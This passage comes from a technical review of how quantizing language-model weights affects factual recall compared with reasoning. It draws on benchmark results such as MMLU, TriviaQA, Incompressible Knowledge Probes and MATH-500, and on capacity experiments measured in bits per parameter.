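| Q2_K, AIME | 0 | 64 | 86 |

With the smaller file, the models recover most of their lost MMLU score between 1.7B and 8B, and most of their lost MATH-500 score between 8B and 14B. Whether size appears to restore mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning therefore depends on which two sizes someone compares.

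Training text also affects reasoning and knowledge differently. Adding long reasoning traces to the training mixture raised the 2-bit models' MATH-500 scores by 26.3, 5.6 and 2.1 points, from the smallest model to the largest, but raised their MMLU scores by only 1.8, 1.1 and 1.0 points. The 1.7B model therefore recovered a large part of its lost reasoning with little change in what it could recall.

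### What MMLU leaves out

MMLU is a doubtful measure of stored facts because some of its questions require calculation or deduction, and a model can improve on those without learning any facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses this to explain why small models keep catching up on such tests. Li cites the "Densing Law", an estimate that model ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, and the observation that a 7B model from 2026 can match a 70B model from 2023 on MMLU. On Li's own test of obscure facts, newer models did no better than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models, accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month after accounting for size, which is indistinguishable from zero. The Densing Law predicts a rise of 0.0129 a month.

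The other problem is that multiple-choice questions include the answer. Suppose rounding leaves a model unable to produce a fact but still able to reject two of the four options. It will score 50% by guessing between the other two, which the retention formula converts to a third of its original ability. Such cases may be common, because when Zhou and colleagues' 4-bit models got a fact wrong, the right answer was usually still among their top few candidates, and a list of options would often let them pick it.

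*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes a related gap in small quantized models, which can still write rare words that they can no longer define. It suggests that models store the meanings of rare words with less redundancy because they see those words less often in training. A simpler possibility it mentions is that the gap comes from the model's uncertainty. In an earlier experiment, quantization changed the answers a full-precision model was least sure of three to eleven times more often than the ones it was sure of, and rare words are likely to be among the uncertain ones.

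Sukthanker and Cameron's broader tests of Qwen3-1.7B show how much the test format matters. Before training on long traces, the 2-bit model kept 80% or more of its raw score on most knowledge and commonsense tests, but only about half on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer. It also kept about half on MATH-500, so if TriviaQA is the measure of knowledge, knowledge and reasoning suffered about equally at this size. Sukthanker and Cameron report these broader results only for the 1.7B model.

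The models' MMLU scores may also benefit from the training text, which included MMLU's auxiliary questions (without the answers) and Wikipedia articles. Removing both from the quantization-aware training lowered the 1.7B model's MMLU score from 49.9% to 47.8% and its retention from 82% to 75%, while its MATH-500 score barely changed.

### Open answers at different model sizes

Few experiments measure open-answer recall at several model sizes, and those that do mostly use 4 bits or more. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete 9,696 facts, such as the current head of a company or the mother of a public figure. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent. BitsAndBytes is a rounding method that needs no calibration text.

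| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit GPTQ | 4-bit BitsAndBytes | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.2 |

They conclude that smaller models lose more accuracy, but these figures hardly support that. With BitsAndBytes and AWQ, both sizes kept about 96% of their accuracy. The 14B model's GPTQ score would even suggest that larger models lose more, but that score seems to come from a faulty run, because the same file did nearly as well as the original model on another fact test (32.2% against 35.2%).

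Quantization mainly lowered accuracy on facts that the models already recalled unreliably. The 7B model named every capital city correctly at every precision. At 4 bits, its accuracy on questions about people's mothers dropped from 39% to between 32% and 34%, and the 14B model's dropped from 59% to between 49% and 53%.

*You Had One Job* (2025) reports TriviaQA results for models further apart in size, with weights at about 4 bits, judging by the file sizes. The results conflict on whether size protects recall. GPTQ cut Qwen2.5-3B's exact-match score from 17.2% to 7.2% but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 16.9% to 16.0%. With AWQ, the 7B model fell to 7.0%, below the 3B model's 9.7%. The unquantized 7B model also scored no better than the unquantized 3B model, and the older Qwen2-7B rose from 0.7% to 14.8% after quantization. Exact match requires an answer in the expected form, so these scores probably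 reflect formatting as much as knowledge.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied which facts models lose when quantized. They mainly rounded activations rather than weights to 4 bits, but their conclusions held when they rounded both. On three models of 1.7B to 3B, perplexity rose by 6–16% while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 10–17%. When the models were given a passage containing the answer, accuracy fell by at most 6%. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three models could recall as one that all of them could.

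### Qwen3.6-27B and 1,400 trivia questions

Li designed the Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP) so that a model couldn't work out the answers. The test has 200 questions in each of seven tiers, from common knowledge to facts that appear on very few web pages. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. For the harder tiers, Li took entities from the Wikidata database and from records of computer science researchers, because a language model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. He removed questions whose answers a rule could produce.

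Across 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, IKP accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.91). The question selection favours such a trend, since Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This suggests total size is the better guide to how much such a model can recall, but it doesn't show which count determines the damage from rounding.

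In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, a post on the company Quesma's website, Migdał ran the test on 55 quantized files of Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives the unquantized model's scores, with an example from each tier.

| Tier | Example | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The strait between Sicily and the mainland | 99.5 |
| 2 | Saturn's second-largest moon | 97.5 |
| 3 | The composer of *Prince Igor* | 78.5 |
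| 4 | The highest mountain in Oceania | 38 |
| 5 | The founding year of Norway's Olympic museum | 10 |
| 6 | A particular researcher's field | 3 |
| 7 | The opening year of a small Spanish bridge | 4 |

The average score is 47%. Files above 20 GB, which store 5 bits or more per weight, scored as well as the original model. Good 4-bit files scored slightly lower, and scores dropped at 3 bits and dropped faster at 2. Migdał reports that the models lost the most obscure facts first, but the top tiers are not very reliable evidence for this because the original model answered only about 6 of the 200 questions in tier 6 and 8 in tier 7.

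He calls the loss nonlinear because it doesn't follow the line that connects models of different sizes. Along that line, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points, so halving the parameter count lowers the score by about 5 points at any size. Quantizing from 16 bits to 8 halves the file without lowering the score, but a similar cut from a good 4-bit file lowers it a lot. The score does fall in a straight line (correlation −0.98) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the quantized model's next-token probabilities are from the original's.

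Migdał argues that mild rounding removes only needless detail. Stronger rounding, on this account, damages the model indiscriminately, while a smaller model was at least trained to make the best use of its weights. This fits the arithmetic of rounding, where each bit removed adds more error than the one before.

He advises people short of memory to choose the largest model that fits after quantization and to stay at 4 bits or above. On his chart, the 4-bit files of Qwen3.6-27B are well above other models of the same file size. But smaller models also tolerate 4-bit rounding, so below 4 bits, a large model at 2 bits is best compared with one that has half as many weights at 4 bits. By his trend line, the larger model has more knowledge only if going from 4 bits to 2 lowers its score by less than about 5 points.

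On MMLU, the trained 2-bit Qwen3 1.7B model scored 47.0%, well ahead of the 8-bit 0.6B model, which scored 40.1% with a slightly larger file. At larger sizes, the bigger model's advantage in knowledge nearly disappears. The 2-bit 14B model scored 70.5%, while the 4-bit 4B model scored 68.3% in two-thirds of the memory. These comparisons favour more weights for knowledge, whereas the same models' mathematics scores favoured more bits per weight. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that 4 bits was usually best on GPQA-Diamond but not on AIME.

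### How many facts a weight can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage itself. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a name and six random attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender), and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Because the attributes are random, a model can't infer them, and the amount of information is known exactly. They calculated

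capacity = number of people × (bits per person − the model's remaining loss in bits) / parameter count

The six attributes hold 47.6 bits per person. In a set of a million people, specifying the names adds about 7 bits per person, for a total of about 55 million bits. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, so storing this set would take about 27 million parameters. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

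Rounding the finished models to 8 bits with GPTQ left the capacity unchanged. Rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter, so storing facts about the same million people would take about 78 million parameters. In this experiment, a gigabyte of 8-bit weights therefore holds about 40% more facts than a gigabyte of 4-bit weights, despite having half as many weights.

This result for 4 bits is much worse than the one Migdał found in Qwen3.6-27B. One likely reason is that Allen-Zhu and Li measured models filled to their limit, so no weight had spare precision. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested this idea more directly with the same kind of biographies, using models of up to 50 million parameters that had ternary weights throughout training. With the number of people fixed at 371,000, the ternary model kept 49% of the full-precision model's capacity at 25 million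 parameters and 78% at 50 million. Both ternary models stored between 0.3 and 0.4 bits per parameter, but the larger one needed fewer bits per parameter to hold the same facts.

When the number of people grew in step with the model, retention under the usual training schedule fell from 36% at 2.5 million parameters to 6% at 50 million. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced most of that decline to a training instability in which the larger models learned the facts and then lost them as the learning rate passed slowly through a harmful range. When the learning rate dropped faster at the end of training, retention stayed at 24% to 26% from 10 to 50 million parameters.

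If this carries over to real models, a larger model should keep more of a fixed set of familiar facts after quantization because it has spare capacity, but it should still lose many of the rare facts that smaller models never learn. Standard knowledge tests mostly cover familiar facts.

How well these results transfer to real models is uncertain. In the same study, rounding finished 25M models to 4 bits with GPTQ left a knowledge capacity of only 0.14 bits per parameter, a fifth of Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, and rounding them to 3 bits left none. Real 3-bit models keep many facts, and Qwen3-14B kept 84% of its accuracy on Zhou and colleagues' knowledge tests. The capacity formula scores a confident wrong answer lower than not knowing, so a model can score zero and still get some facts right.

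*Spectra* (2024), by contrast, found no significant loss of knowledge in models trained with ternary weights, unlike models rounded with GPTQ after training. It tested models of 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, MMLU and a science test. The models were trained on 300 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and may have learned far fewer facts than their weights could store.

### Whether a long trace can repair an error

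Intuitively, making a quantized model larger should restore reasoning more than recall. A model usually can't derive a lost fact from anything else, so the answer is gone if the weights held only one usable copy. But it can check a calculation, notice a slip and try again. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a quantized model gets any single fact or step right with probability p, notices 80% of its reasoning slips and retries each of those once. It would recall a fact with probability p but get a reasoning step right with probability p + 0.8p(1 − p).

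| Probability of success (%) | p = 0.90 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 90 | 98 |
| 10 steps, no checking | 35 | 82 |
| 10 steps, with checking | 75 | 96 |
| 50 steps, with checking | 24 | 81 |

If the larger model has the higher p, reasoning gains far more from size than recall does, though long problems still lag behind. This pattern resembles the MMLU and AIME results. But reasoning also gains more than recall in the rows without checking, so the resemblance is not evidence that checking causes the larger gain.

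The available experiments show little sign that small 2-bit models correct their own mistakes. When Sukthanker and Cameron gave Qwen3-1.7B more tokens to think, the full-precision model improved a good deal, but the 2-bit versions gained little and several got worse. If those versions were catching their mistakes, the extra tokens should have helped. Larger models may differ. In Lian and colleagues' tests, the 3-bit Qwen3-30B kept its accuracy while writing 19% more, which is consistent with it correcting extra mistakes. But even models that finish reasoning don't always recover fully, as the 2-bit Qwen3-32B completed 98% of its reasoning traces on the commonsense test WinoGrande and still lost 11 points.

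All of these results use only final answers and trace lengths, so they can't distinguish a model that corrects its errors from one that makes fewer. A direct test would insert the same error partway through a trace and count how often models of each size and bit width recover from it. A similar test for knowledge would prompt for one fact in many different wordings, to see whether larger models still have more than one way to recall it after rounding.
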